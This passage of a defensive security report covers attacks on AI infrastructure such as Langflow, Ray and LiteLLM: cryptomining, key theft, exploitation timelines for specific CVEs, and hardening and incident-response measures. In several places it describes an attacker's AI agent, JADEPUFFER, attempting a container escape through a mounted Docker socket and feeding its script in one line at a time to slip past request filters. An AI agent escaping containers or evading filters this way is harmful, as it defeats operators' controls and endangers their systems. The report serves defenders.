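That is nearly $5,000 a day. If the company owns the machines or has rented them for the year, the loss is mostly delayed work. If its cloud account adds machines automatically when the cluster is busy, the miner can trigger new rentals, and the bill could exceed this estimate. A smaller company with a single A100, a GPU that the attackers sought out, would lose $72 to $96 a day at Lumelsky and Elbaz's price of $3 to $4 an hour.

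A stolen provider key has no such physical limit, so the thief can keep spending until the account reaches a cap or somebody revokes the key. A virtual key with a monthly budget of $500 limits the loss to $500 a month, unless the thief has also taken the gateway's master key.

### Different motives, similar break-ins

| Case | What the attackers did | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay | Mined cryptocurrency, read password hashes | Money from mining, perhaps further access |
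| ShadowRay 2.0 | Mined, took database credentials, attacked other systems | Money from several sources |
| LiteLLM gateway | Copied provider and virtual keys, prepared a miner | Model access and mining |
| RAGFlow | Captured new provider keys | Model access, to use or sell |
| Kestra | Read other containers' settings, mined | Quick money and credentials |
| Flodrix | Recruited servers for denial-of-service attacks | Control of machines for attacking others |
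| ARTEX on GitHub | Used leaked secrets to act inside organisations | Probably differs between groups |

Many of these attackers had little interest in AI itself. The miner at Kestra and the Flodrix program would have run just as well on an ordinary web server. The RAGFlow thieves, by contrast, had studied how the application stores its model settings, and the LiteLLM intruders knew which database tables held the keys. JADEPUFFER's operator wanted a ransom.

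Having nothing worth stealing doesn't protect a small operator, because miners and botnets can use any machine. The owner is likely to notice mining sooner than the theft of a key, because mining uses electricity and processor time for as long as it continues, while copying a key takes only a moment.

### What incident reports leave out

Published cases probably overrepresent cryptocurrency mining and underrepresent espionage and key theft, because mining is easier to detect. A miner that fills a cluster's processors attracts attention, and mining pools publish rankings in which researchers can look up the attacker. In the first ShadowRay campaign, Oligo Security found one of the attackers ranked 148th among 3,216 miners. A thief who copies a provider key and uses it sparingly leaves much less evidence.

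Oligo Security and Microsoft protect the victims by not naming them. Oligo Security privately told many owners that their clusters were compromised, and it published screenshots with identifying details removed. Readers can check the attackers' domains and programs but not the damage, because outsiders cannot ask the victims what they lost, whether they had backups or how long they took to notice.

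The investigators also have products to sell. *ShadowRay 2.0* ends with a demonstration of Oligo Security's monitoring software, and Microsoft's account lists the alerts that its Defender products can raise. Such companies have good reason to publish cases their products would have caught and to choose the highest plausible estimate of the damage. Their factual claims can still be sound. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Traced Back to 2020 Cryptojacking Operation* notes that GitLab and the security company Mandiant took part in the TeamPCP investigation. The part of the attribution that relies on GitLab's sign-in records is more credible than the billion-dollar estimate because those records came from outside Oligo Security.

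Microsoft's monitoring recorded the RAGFlow attack in detail but couldn't identify which part of the program was the entry point, because the malicious code ran inside the application's own process. Investigators also interpret similar evidence differently. Lumelsky and Elbaz treat tidy scripts with long comments as a strong sign that a language model wrote them. Microsoft saw much the same features in the code from its three cases but declined to draw a conclusion about who or what had written it.

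These reports also don't show how often break-ins happen. Oligo Security says none of its customers was affected by ShadowRay 2.0 and some of the exposed Ray servers it counted were decoys. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many real clusters were exposed and how many of those the attackers entered, including break-ins that left no visible trace.

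## Vulnerability catalogues: how long known flaws stay useful to attackers

Vulnerability catalogues can't provide a rate of break-ins either, but their dates indicate how soon attackers start using a published flaw and how long they keep using it. The table covers ten flaws in Langflow and Ray. A dash marks an unclear date, and "by" marks the latest possible date.

| Flaw | Reported to the developers | Made public | Fixed | First known exploitation | Added to the KEV catalogue |
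|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-48022 (Ray) | 2023 | November 2023 | Optional login from 26 November 2025 | By 21 February 2024 | — |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 2023, in an open GitHub issue | 7 April 2025 | March 2025 | By 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | — | 2025 | Version 1.7.0 | By 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2025-62593 (Ray) | — | November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | By August 2026 | August 2026 |
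| CVE-2026-0769 | 18 July 2025 | 9 January 2026 | — | 23 June 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | — | 9 January 2026 | — | 29 August 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | — | 17 March 2026 | Mid-April 2026 or earlier | About 20 hours later | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | — | 20 March 2026 | Already fixed in 1.7.1 | By 11 August 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | January 2026 | 27 March 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | 20 May 2026 | Not by 30 October 2026 |
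| CVE-2026-9198 | — | 2 July 2026 | Version 1.10.1 | By 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |

The exploitation dates are the least certain, because they record only the earliest attack that somebody noticed and published. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026), in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, describe a Langflow decoy that an attacker entered on 20 May through CVE-2026-5027, the file-upload flaw. Their employer, VulnCheck, added the flaw to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June, 19 days later. Dates also differ between observers. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-33497 on 11 August, but the security company CrowdSec first saw an attempt to exploit it on 19 August.

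### Attacks within a day

Attackers were quickest to exploit CVE-2026-33017, the flaw in Langflow's public flows. CISA listed it eight days after the advisory, and Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* gives 8 April as the deadline for federal agencies to deal with it. Langflow 1.9.0 came out about a week after that deadline. If the US National Vulnerability Database is right that every earlier version was vulnerable, agencies could not have updated in time and would have had to block the endpoint or switch Langflow off. However, OSV's version range is consistent with an earlier fix.

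Such speed is common but not the rule. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities in all kinds of software whose exploitation first became known in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 23% of them on or before the day their CVEs were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120.

### Attacks after months of quiet

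CVE-2026-0768, one of the flaws in Langflow's code validator, had been public for 232 days when attacks began in late August. When CISA assessed it in January, the agency found no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate an attack and gain total control, according to MITRE's official record.

Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports more than 50 detections on VulnCheck's decoys on the first morning. The attackers looked for OpenAI and Amazon keys, and VulnCheck knew of no public exploit code. It is unclear why they waited so long, but they may have had little need for this flaw because CVE-2025-3248 already let them run code through the same endpoint on older servers.

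The delay before attackers tried to exploit CVE-2026-33497 is easier to explain. This flaw lets a stranger read files on a Langflow server, including the key that signs login tokens, and anyone with that key can forge an administrator's token. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports little activity after the March advisory, although it included a demonstration. On 13 July somebody published a ready-made test for a popular scanning tool, and attempts followed in August. The timing is consistent with attackers waiting for convenient tools, but it doesn't prove that the test prompted the attempts.

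CrowdSec counted 275 source addresses between 19 and 31 August, most of them in one Amazon data centre region. Almost all the activity fell within a few days. CrowdSec suspects that the attackers were collecting keys to use later. If so, the danger could continue after the drop in traffic.

A flaw can still be dangerous after several months without an attack. About 30% of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's half-year count had been public for more than a year before anyone reported exploitation.

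### A patched flaw that still works

CVE-2025-3248 had been fixed for more than a year when JADEPUFFER's agent used it. Another attacker used it on 22 April 2026 to enter a VulnCheck decoy and stayed for two months. Reiter and colleagues describe how this attacker installed a miner in May, switched off the machine's audit log in June and then used CVE-2026-0769 to plant another program. By late June the attacker was using the decoy to scan for more victims.

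The attacks continued into the autumn. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) collects public posts about the flaw, including one from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning. GreyNoise recorded 3,968 connection attempts in one week of September 2026. Posts from November describe an attacker using the flaw against a VulnCheck decoy about 19 months after the fix. The attack came from an address that Microsoft had linked to AI agents hunting for leaked secrets on GitHub. The attacker was after the provider and cloud keys stored in Langflow, and found a way to decrypt them.

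A flaw stays useful to attackers for as long as enough servers remain unpatched. VulnCheck can still see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers among the roughly 7,000 exposed on the internet. That share is small, but an automated attack takes almost no effort to repeat, so an attacker can try every exposed server.

### How long the fix for CVE-2026-5027 took

Tenable, the security company that found CVE-2026-5027 in Langflow, tried to contact Langflow's developers three times in January and February, then published the flaw on 27 March, according to The Hacker News (2026). Tenable (2026) names version 1.9.0 as the solution, and the developers released that version in mid-April. The Stack, citing Tenable's timeline, reported that the developers took six months to acknowledge and fix the flaw, but these dates put the release less than four months after Tenable first tried to contact them.

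The fix therefore came 10 to 15 weeks after the first contact, depending on when in January Tenable wrote. The Stack may have counted up to June, when Tenable passed on the developers' confirmation of the fix. There is still reason to criticise the developers, because the flaw was public for almost three weeks before users could install a fix. But the first known attack came five weeks after the fix was released, so operators who updated promptly were protected from it.

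### AI tools in the KEV catalogue

The KEV catalogue contains at least ten flaws in at least five tools used to build or run AI applications. Six are in Langflow, according to The Hacker News, which checked the catalogue's update of 30 October 2026. The others are in Ray, LiteLLM, Kestra and n8n.

SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* describes the n8n flaw, which lets someone with an account run code. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers flaws in LiteLLM and Kestra that CISA added in early September. The same update included Starlette, a general web framework that LiteLLM depends on. Counting Starlette as AI software would raise the total number of AI entries, and treating n8n and Kestra as ordinary workflow tools would lower it.

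Flaws in AI tools make up a small part of the catalogue. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions from January to 27 November. At least nine of the ten flaws are among them, and nine would be just under 3% of the total.

CISA's deadlines for federal agencies have become much shorter. It gave them 21 days to deal with CVE-2025-3248 in May 2025 and 14 days for CVE-2026-33017 in March 2026. In August 2026 the deadline for Ray's browser flaw, CVE-2025-62593, was three days, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026). A fix for Ray had been available for almost nine months by then, so an agency that waited for the listing would have left the flaw open all that time.

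### What the catalogue misses

By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck had listed 12 Langflow flaws as exploited. Six, including CVE-2026-5027, were still missing from CISA's catalogue at the end of October. CVE-2026-0768, which attackers began exploiting after VulnCheck compiled that list, was also missing.

Several factors could explain why CISA has not listed CVE-2026-0768. Attacks on it look much like attacks on CVE-2025-3248, which CISA already lists. The Zero Day Initiative published it without a patch, and CISA requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw. The evidence of exploitation may also have seemed too weak. GCVE records successful exploitation, but with only 70% confidence.

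When CISA does list a flaw, it may do so late. It listed the six Langflow flaws that appear on both lists between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck did. The longest delay was for CVE-2026-0770, which VulnCheck listed in February and CISA in July. CISA listed CVE-2025-34291, which attackers exploit through a user's browser, 118 days after VulnCheck.

The gap extends beyond Langflow. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoys, and CISA had added only 12 of these to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits from showing that the free government list is incomplete, but anyone can compare the two lists. CISA calls the catalog "the authoritative source" on exploited vulnerabilities, but recommends it only as an input to an organisation's own priorities.

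Disputed flaws don't fit the catalogue's rules well. Ray's missing login had a CVE number, but for two years Anyscale's only remedy was to isolate the network. It is debatable whether this would satisfy CISA's requirement for a clear remedy.

In JADEPUFFER's second attack, the attacker entered the container through a listed flaw in Langflow. A mounted Docker socket offered a possible way out, but it has no CVE number and so can't be listed. An operator who fixed everything in the catalogue would have kept that attacker out of Langflow, but the socket would still have been available to a later intruder who got in through an unlisted flaw.

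### Severity scores and the order of attacks

A CVSS score leaves out how many servers run the software, whether exploit code is available and whether attackers already have a simpler way in. These factors seem to have mattered more than severity in Langflow's case, since the scores don't match the order in which attackers used the flaws:

| Langflow flaw | CVSS score | From publication to first known exploitation |
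|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | About 1 day |
| CVE-2025-3248 | 9.8 | At most 5 days |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | At most 33 days |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | 54 days |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 8.7 | At most 144 days |
| CVE-2026-0769 | 9.8 | 165 days |
| CVE-2026-0768 | 9.8 | 232 days |

Small differences between the scores mean little, because the scores come from different versions of the formula. CrowdSec notes that CVE-2026-33497 scores 8.7 under the newer version and 7.5 under the older one.

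All seven flaws in the table were eventually exploited, but most vulnerabilities are never known to be exploited. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to newly published CVEs fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A team that rushes to fix every flaw with a severity score above 9 will therefore spend much of its time on flaws that nobody attacks, and may postpone fixing an exploited flaw that scores 8.8.

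Parts of the score are still useful. Rapid7 reports that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user interaction, up from 53% a year earlier. But many flaws in web services require no user interaction, so this property can't distinguish the few that attackers will choose from the rest.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It distinguishes between flaws with the same CVSS score, but it can be badly wrong. Expel, a company that monitors clients' systems for attacks, lists an EPSS score of 100% for CVE-2025-3248 and 17% for CVE-2026-9198. GCVE's entry for CVE-2026-0768 gives a score of about 2%, yet also reports that the flaw has been exploited.

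### Are AI tools worse than other web software?

Expel tracked more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors in August 2026 and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them. This figure isn't comparable with VulnCheck's 1.4% for all software, because Expel's evidence includes public demonstrations and high EPSS scores as well as attacks. Expel's total also covers several years, whereas VulnCheck compares additions within one half-year.

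The number of CVEs per product is no better a measure of quality, because it also depends on how hard researchers look. Expel counted 161 for n8n, 121 for Langflow, 96 for Flowise and 30 for Ollama. IBM's batch of records in late October added about a quarter to Langflow's total.

Counts of exploited flaws are more informative. AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 exploited flaws in VulnCheck's count, or just under 6%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* gives 163 for content management systems, the programs behind many ordinary websites, and 68 for network devices such as firewalls. These counts do not adjust for the number of installations, and there are far more WordPress sites than Langflow servers. VulnCheck's AI category is also broad enough to include Budibase, a tool for building general business applications.

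Closer observation probably explains part of the rise in exploited AI flaws. Before 2026 there was evidence of attacks on only one Langflow flaw. VulnCheck then set up Langflow decoys, and by August the number of Langflow flaws with evidence of attacks had reached 12. VulnCheck's own decoys detected attacks on ten of the 28 exploited AI flaws in its half-year count (36%), compared with 51 of the 467 exploited flaws in all other software (11%). Attackers may be trying AI flaws against more machines, VulnCheck may have been watching AI tools more closely, or both.

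Missing logins also aren't unique to AI tools. Rapid7 reports that disclosures of flaws caused by missing authentication rose 247% in a year across all software. The available counts therefore don't establish that AI tools have more exploitable flaws than comparable web software. The stronger reason for concern is that Langflow and Ray run code by design, so a missing login does more harm there than on most web services.

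## Hardening: which measures stop which step

Operators can't know which flaw attackers will use next, but they can limit what an intruder gains from it. Suppose a company runs Langflow in a container on a GPU server that anyone on the internet can reach. Langflow's environment settings contain provider keys, the operator has mounted the Docker socket in the container, and the company's fine-tuned models are on the same machine. An attack could take six steps:

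1. The attacker reaches Langflow over the internet.
2. A flaw or a missing login lets the attacker run code in the container.
3. The code copies keys and passwords.
4. It finds the Docker socket and sends commands to the daemon.
5. The daemon starts a container that gives the attacker root on the host.
6. The attacker encrypts or deletes the model files.

JADEPUFFER's agent attempted this whole sequence in its second attack, probably on a decoy, although nothing shows that the last two steps succeeded.

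The table lists the main measures, and its last column gives the type of evidence for each. "Tests" means that researchers tried the measure, tried to defeat it or analysed whether it stops known flaws. "Incidents" means that attackers used the step it removes on real systems or decoys. "Judgement" means that the case for the measure is based on expert advice and on how the software works. None of this evidence shows how many break-ins a measure prevents, because that would require comparing similar servers with and without it.

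| Measure | Step it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private network with a login proxy | 1 | Stolen accounts, insiders, some browser attacks | Every user and program needs a login | Incidents |
| Login in the tool, on by default | 2, for strangers | Login bypasses, anyone with an account | Small | Scans, tests |
| Prompt patching | 2, for known flaws | Unfixed flaws, intruders already inside | Downtime, risk of a malicious release | Incidents |
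| Short-lived secrets outside the environment | Part of 3 | An intruder can still request them | A secret store and automatic renewal | Incidents, judgement |
| Outbound traffic limits | Part of 3, and downloads | Data sent in replies or through permitted services | Approval for each new connection | Incidents, judgement |
| No Docker socket | 4 | Kernel flaws, other risky settings | None for Langflow | Incidents |
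| Socket proxy that forbids creating containers | 5, by way of the socket | Other containers' settings may leak | Upkeep of the rules | Judgement |
| No root or extra privileges in the container | Some other routes to 5 | The socket, if the program can use it | Permission errors | Tests |
| Rootless Docker | 5 | Every file the Docker user can change | Extra setup for GPUs and networking | Tests |
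| gVisor or a small virtual machine | Most kernel routes to 5 | Shared folders, parts of the GPU driver | Speed, harder GPU sharing | Tests, judgement |
| Immutable copies of models | Permanent loss in 6 | Theft, work since the last copy | Storage | Judgement |
| Alerts on container creation | None alone | Attacks faster than the response | Somebody has to respond | Incidents |

### A private network and a login in front

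Langflow's *API keys and authentication* page tells operators never to expose the tool's ports directly to the internet. It recommends turning off automatic login, replacing the default secret key, and placing the server behind a reverse proxy with a login. The proxy receives every request and forwards only those from logged-in users, so strangers can't reach any Langflow endpoint, even one that lacks its own check. The proxy would have stopped the anonymous attacks on the code checker and the automatic-login endpoint, and it works equally well for a Ray dashboard.

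The proxy doesn't protect Langflow from attackers who can reach its port directly. Docker's published ports can bypass the ufw firewall, so an operator should publish Langflow's port only on the host's internal address, or not at all, and then test from outside that the port is unreachable.

Visitors to public flows have no account, so they cannot log in at the proxy. An operator who exempts the public-flow endpoint from that login exposes the code that contained CVE-2026-33017. A safer option is a small web application in front of Langflow that passes on only the text of the visitor's question. This application takes time to build, and a visitor can still attempt prompt injection through the question.

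The proxy may not stop attacks through a user's browser either. If it identifies users by a cookie that browsers attach to requests from other sites, a malicious page can send requests through the proxy as that user. Operators should restrict the cookie to requests from the same site.

An AI gateway needs its own login and a second barrier, such as a proxy with a separate login. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Hundreds also had a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let a caller open an MCP session with any made-up token. Even a strong master key would not have blocked those sessions. The proxy's login runs on separate code, so an attacker would need a way past both.

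Shriki also reports a flaw in LiteLLM that could let a logged-in attacker run code as root (CVE-2026-59821). The attacker would use LiteLLM's custom "guardrails", which are checks on prompts and answers that users can write themselves. Restricting administrative functions to a few people and a separate network address reduces that risk.

Logins that are on by default, as in Langflow 1.13 and the upcoming Ray 2.61, help operators who never change the settings. In the survey by Hou and colleagues, thousands of Ollama servers answered strangers' requests, but almost no Open WebUI servers did. Open WebUI has a login and Ollama does not. The two products differ in other ways, but such a large gap is hard to explain without the login.

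### Patching in order of risk

CISA's June 2026 directive to US agencies offers a workable way to rank flaws. According to Tenable, it uses four yes-or-no criteria: exposure, known exploitation, ease of automation and total control for the attacker. The 16 possible combinations lead to five levels of deadline. CISA publishes the answers to the last three criteria for every CVE, so an agency has to work out only its own exposure. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria. Tenable says the same deadline applies to any flaw in the KEV catalogue that gives an attacker total control, even on a machine that isn't exposed to the internet.

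CISA recommends the approach to other organisations too. But the catalogue misses many of the Langflow flaws that attackers use, so a company that runs AI tools should adjust the order:

1. Exposed tools with a flaw that attackers are using, according to CISA or a private list such as VulnCheck's.
2. Exposed tools with a flaw that lets a stranger run code, even if nobody has reported an attack.
3. Private tools that hold valuable keys or that a developer's browser can reach.
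4. Container software such as runc and the NVIDIA toolkit. This moves up to second place if the host runs images from strangers.
5. Everything else, on a regular schedule.

Most organisations patch much more slowly than this requires. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from Verizon's annual data breach report and a comment on it by Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue last year, and the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw within a day, as they did with CVE-2026-33017.

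Some flaws have no fix when attackers begin using them, and others have no workaround. The Hacker News reports that IBM offers no workaround for the Langflow flaws of October 2026, so an operator who can't upgrade should take the server off the internet until they can.

Users can also easily install the wrong version. Langflow 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 came out on the same day, and only 1.13.0 fixes those flaws. In July, Clark advised Langflow users to install version 1.3.0 or later. Version 1.3.0 fixes the flaw JADEPUFFER used but not several others that attackers were already exploiting.

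Operators who install every new release immediately risk being the first to run a compromised one. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a LiteLLM release that contained code for stealing credentials. The code used a startup hook, which Python runs whenever it starts, so it could run before the gateway received any requests.

A reasonable compromise is to delay ordinary releases by a week or so, which gives others time to find any malicious code. Security fixes for exposed tools can't wait that long, but an operator can first run the new version on a test machine without real keys and watch what it connects to. Recording the exact version and checksum of each package prevents an unexpected replacement, but doesn't help if the operator approves a release that was malicious from the beginning.

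### Keys that an intruder can't simply copy

In the LiteLLM break-in that Microsoft investigated, the intruders first read the gateway's environment settings. Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a managed secret store rather than in those settings. The store releases a key only to programs the operator has approved. Clark gives the same advice for servers that run Langflow.

A secret store lets the operator restrict each program to the keys it needs, record every request, and replace a key in one place. An intruder who controls a program can usually still fetch that program's keys, but in Langflow this means the two or three keys that its flows use rather than everything in a settings file.

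Short-lived credentials give more protection, because a stolen copy soon stops working. The big cloud companies issue them through managed identities, which let a program request temporary credentials instead of storing a permanent key. But a malicious request is hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. Containers that run models have good reasons to request credentials all the time, as Microsoft points out in an article about them. When a malicious package requests credentials 86 seconds after somebody installs it, the request looks routine in the records. The identity therefore needs narrow permissions, since nobody is likely to notice its misuse in time.

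Short credential lifetimes do little against automated thieves. In one decoy experiment, thieves tried stolen Amazon credentials within ten seconds, so even a credential that expires after 15 minutes would have worked. A spending cap limits the damage however quickly a thief acts, and Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with such a cap. The gateway still has to hold the provider keys, so it should have the strictest protection of any machine in the system.

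### Limits on outgoing connections

Most servers are allowed to connect to any address on the internet. Intruders rely on this to download programs, receive commands through reverse shells and send out what they steal. Microsoft recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only connections to the services a tool needs, such as a model provider and a database.

Such a rule would have interfered with all three break-ins Microsoft described. The LiteLLM intruders sent stolen keys to ordinary domain names. Their programs also contacted bare internet addresses and a domain name that contained such an address, which helped them evade filters based on a domain's reputation. None of these destinations would be on a list of permitted services. Blocking unusual ports would have been less effective, because the miner on the Kestra server used port 443, the standard port for secure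 websites.

Attackers can get around limits on outbound traffic in several ways. The credential thief that InferD recorded returned its results in the reply to an incoming request, which outbound rules don't block. The intruders in the Kestra case put data in Kestra's own storage. An intruder can also hide small amounts of data in DNS lookups, so Microsoft advises operators to filter and log those lookups as well.

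This measure takes little work for a gateway, which connects to only a few providers. It can be a constant nuisance for Langflow users, because they use the tool to connect to new services. Somebody has to approve each service, and if that takes a week, developers will look for a way around the measure.

### Containers without the socket, root or extra privileges

Of the measures in the table, removing the Docker socket offers the most protection relative to its drawbacks. It stops the example attack at step 4, and operators lose nothing because Langflow doesn't need the socket.

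An intruder without a socket will look for other routes, so the remaining container settings also matter. A program should run as an ordinary user, without privileged mode or capabilities it doesn't use. Clark also recommends blocking the execution of programs stored in folders that Langflow can write to. This would hinder a downloaded miner or ENCFORGE, but not a Python script, because the Python interpreter is in another folder and can read the script from anywhere. A read-only file system inside the container prevents the kind of tampering with the application that happened at RAGFlow, though many tools need at least one writable folder for uploads and temporary files.

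Kubernetes administrators can enforce most of this for everyone. The "baseline" level of the Pod Security Standards rejects privileged pods and pods that mount host files or folders, including the Docker socket. The stricter "restricted" level also requires programs to run as a non-root user. Some monitoring and GPU software fails under these rules and needs an exemption, and an intruder could use any exemption to become root.

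### Socket proxies

Some tools have to control containers. If a tool must have access to the socket, Clark recommends a socket proxy that allows only the requests it needs.

A proxy that lets the tool create and start containers without checking their settings leaves the route to root open, whatever else it blocks. JADEPUFFER's final script requested a privileged container with access to the whole host disk. A proxy that read the contents of requests could have rejected this one, but the attacker could then have requested access to a single sensitive folder instead.

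A better design prevents the exposed tool from choosing container settings. The operator writes a small service that has access to the socket and starts only a few approved containers. The tool can request "report-builder", for example, but can't specify an image, a folder or a privilege. An intruder who controls the tool can then do little more than start approved containers at inconvenient times. This design is less flexible, because every new kind of task requires a change to the service.

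### Rootless mode and remapped accounts

Rootless Docker blocks step 5, but it might not protect the models in the example, because an intruder who controls the daemon can still encrypt any files that the Docker user owns. A separate account should own the models, and Docker should have only read access to them.

Mapping a container's root account to an unprivileged host account is easier to add to an existing server than rootless mode. The mapping does little against an intruder who can use the socket, but runc's developers say that either setting stops at least two of the three escape flaws of November 2025. Both can cause file permission problems, and rootless mode also needs extra configuration for GPUs and some kinds of networking.

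### gVisor and small virtual machines

A single flaw in the shared kernel can defeat every setting above. gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, places a program between the container and the kernel that handles most of the container's system calls (requests to the kernel) and passes on only a limited set. Running the container in a small virtual machine gives it a complete kernel of its own.

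gVisor and virtual machines both have drawbacks with GPUs. gVisor forwards GPU commands to the driver on the host, so an intruder may still be able to exploit a flaw in the driver. It also supports only certain driver versions and functions. A virtual machine usually needs a whole GPU, or a fixed share of one on models that allow this, so a company can't divide its hardware as freely between jobs. gVisor also slows down programs that make many system calls, for example by reading thousands of small files.

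Operators can avoid most of this by separating the tools. Langflow, Flowise and LiteLLM don't need a GPU, and they are the tools strangers are most likely to reach. They can run in gVisor or a virtual machine on a cheap server, while the model server runs alone on the GPU machine in a private network. NIST's *Application Container Security Guide* of 2017 gives similar general advice to group containers on a host by purpose, sensitivity and the threats they face. An intruder in Langflow would then need a further flaw in the model server to reach the model files.

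Even strong isolation depends on what access to the host the operator allows. The Docker Sandboxes flaws of September 2026 were in shared folders and socket connections, not in the virtual machine itself. If tools inside a virtual machine can send commands to the host's Docker daemon, the virtual machine does not protect against step 5.

### Copies of models that nobody can change

An intruder with root can delete any backup that the host has permission to delete. Clark therefore recommends offline or immutable copies of production models. The storage service blocks anyone from altering or deleting an immutable copy until a set date. The copy should also belong to a separate account, so that an intruder can't open it with credentials stolen from the host.

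Storage is cheap compared with retraining. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, one copy costs

140 × $0.02 = $2.80 a month

and thirty copies cost $84. Clark puts the cost of rebuilding a customised model at $75,000 or more. Models that anyone can download again need no copy, although the company should note which exact version it used.

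A backup restores only the state it recorded. Clark notes that weeks or months of training can fall between the last backup and the attack. The training data needs a backup too, because the company can't repeat the lost training without it. Search indexes are less urgent to back up, since a program can rebuild them from the original documents.

Immutable copies of a model let an operator detect tampering by comparing the checksum of the model in use with that of the copy, but they do nothing against theft.

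### Alerts on container creation

Alerts are most useful when they fire rarely and for a good reason. Langflow never needs to create a container, so a request from its process to do so is almost certainly an attack. Clark recommends an alert for any application that uses the socket to create containers. That alert would be useless for a workflow tool that creates containers all day, but its operator can watch for requests that combine privileged mode with access to the host's processes or its whole disk. Microsoft suggests a similar signal for gateways that start a command shell, since they have little reason to do so.

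Filters that look for suspicious text in web requests are easier to evade. JADEPUFFER's agent submitted its first escape script one line at a time, so that no single request looked dangerous.

An alert helps stop an attack only if a person or program acts on it. The agent finished its escape scripts within minutes, so at night only an automatic response, such as pausing the container, would have been fast enough. The drawback is that a false alarm would then interrupt a working service. Operators should also send logs to another machine, because an intruder with root access can delete the local ones.

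### After a suspected break-in

CSA Singapore's August 2026 alert about attacks on Langflow recommends only an immediate update. That is the right advice for a server nobody has attacked yet, but on a compromised server an update removes the flaw and leaves the intruder's changes in place. For example, the LiteLLM intruders had added their own login key to a service account, and the RAGFlow intruders had changed the application so that it reloaded their code at every start.

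An operator who suspects a break-in should work through these steps:

1. **Cut the server off from the network, but leave it running.** Restarting it erases whatever is in memory, and deleting a container destroys its files and often its logs. Copy the disk and logs first.
2. **Revoke keys at the same time, from a clean machine.** Disconnecting the server doesn't stop a thief from using a key elsewhere. Clark advises replacing every credential that was exposed on a host that has run a vulnerable version of Langflow, even without signs of theft. For a gateway this includes the provider keys, master key, virtual keys and database password.
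3. **Work out how far the intruder could have got.** If the container had the Docker socket, privileged mode or write access to sensitive host folders, treat the whole host as compromised.
4. **Rebuild from a clean source.** Use a fresh image of a fixed version, and reinstall the host if it may be compromised. Look for added login keys, scheduled tasks and start-up files in any storage that you keep.
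5. **Enter new keys only on the rebuilt system.** Code like that of the RAGFlow intruders would otherwise capture them.
6. **Check what the stolen credentials could open.** This includes the provider's usage records, cloud accounts, databases and any models the company has published.

Langflow needs extra care at the fourth step. According to The Hacker News, Langflow's documentation warns that deleting or reinstalling it can permanently remove a user's flows, so operators should back up the database, secret key and uploaded files. Every flow contains Python code that the server runs, so a backup made after the break-in may bring the intruder's code back. Restoring the old secret key may also let the intruder forge login tokens. It is safer to restore flows from before the break-in, or to read their code first, and to create a new secret key. Credentials encrypted with the old key then have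 to be entered again, which is necessary anyway if they were stolen.

Deleting the miner and installing the update may work against a careless intruder, but the owner has no way of knowing whether the intruder left anything else. An owner with one GPU server will be tempted to skip the rebuild anyway, because it can take the company's models offline for days.

### Operators or makers

Langflow's developers leave most of the hardening to operators. The *Security* page for version 1.8 makes operators responsible for "comprehensive infrastructure isolation". The developers tell anyone who offers the tool to outside customers to give each customer separate processes, storage, networks and databases, and to check logins outside the Langflow container. Anyscale long took a similar position on Ray.

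There are good arguments for this view. Only the operator knows who should have access and which networks are safe. A tool's developers can't see that an operator has mounted the Docker socket or left the only copy of a model on an exposed machine. Many of these tools are also free, and it seems unfair to hold volunteers responsible for how a company sets up its servers.

Official guidance is also written mainly for operators. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and allied agencies helped write, is for organisations that run AI systems that others developed. SecurityWeek summarises its advice on the deployment environment as sound governance and architecture, hardened configurations and protected networks. CISA (2026) and agencies from four other countries have since published guidance on adopting AI agents. The NSA's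 advice on AI supply chains is for a broader audience. TechInformed reports that it is for organisations that develop, deploy or buy AI systems, and that buyers should use it to decide what to ask and require of vendors. All this guidance is based more on expert judgement than on measured results.

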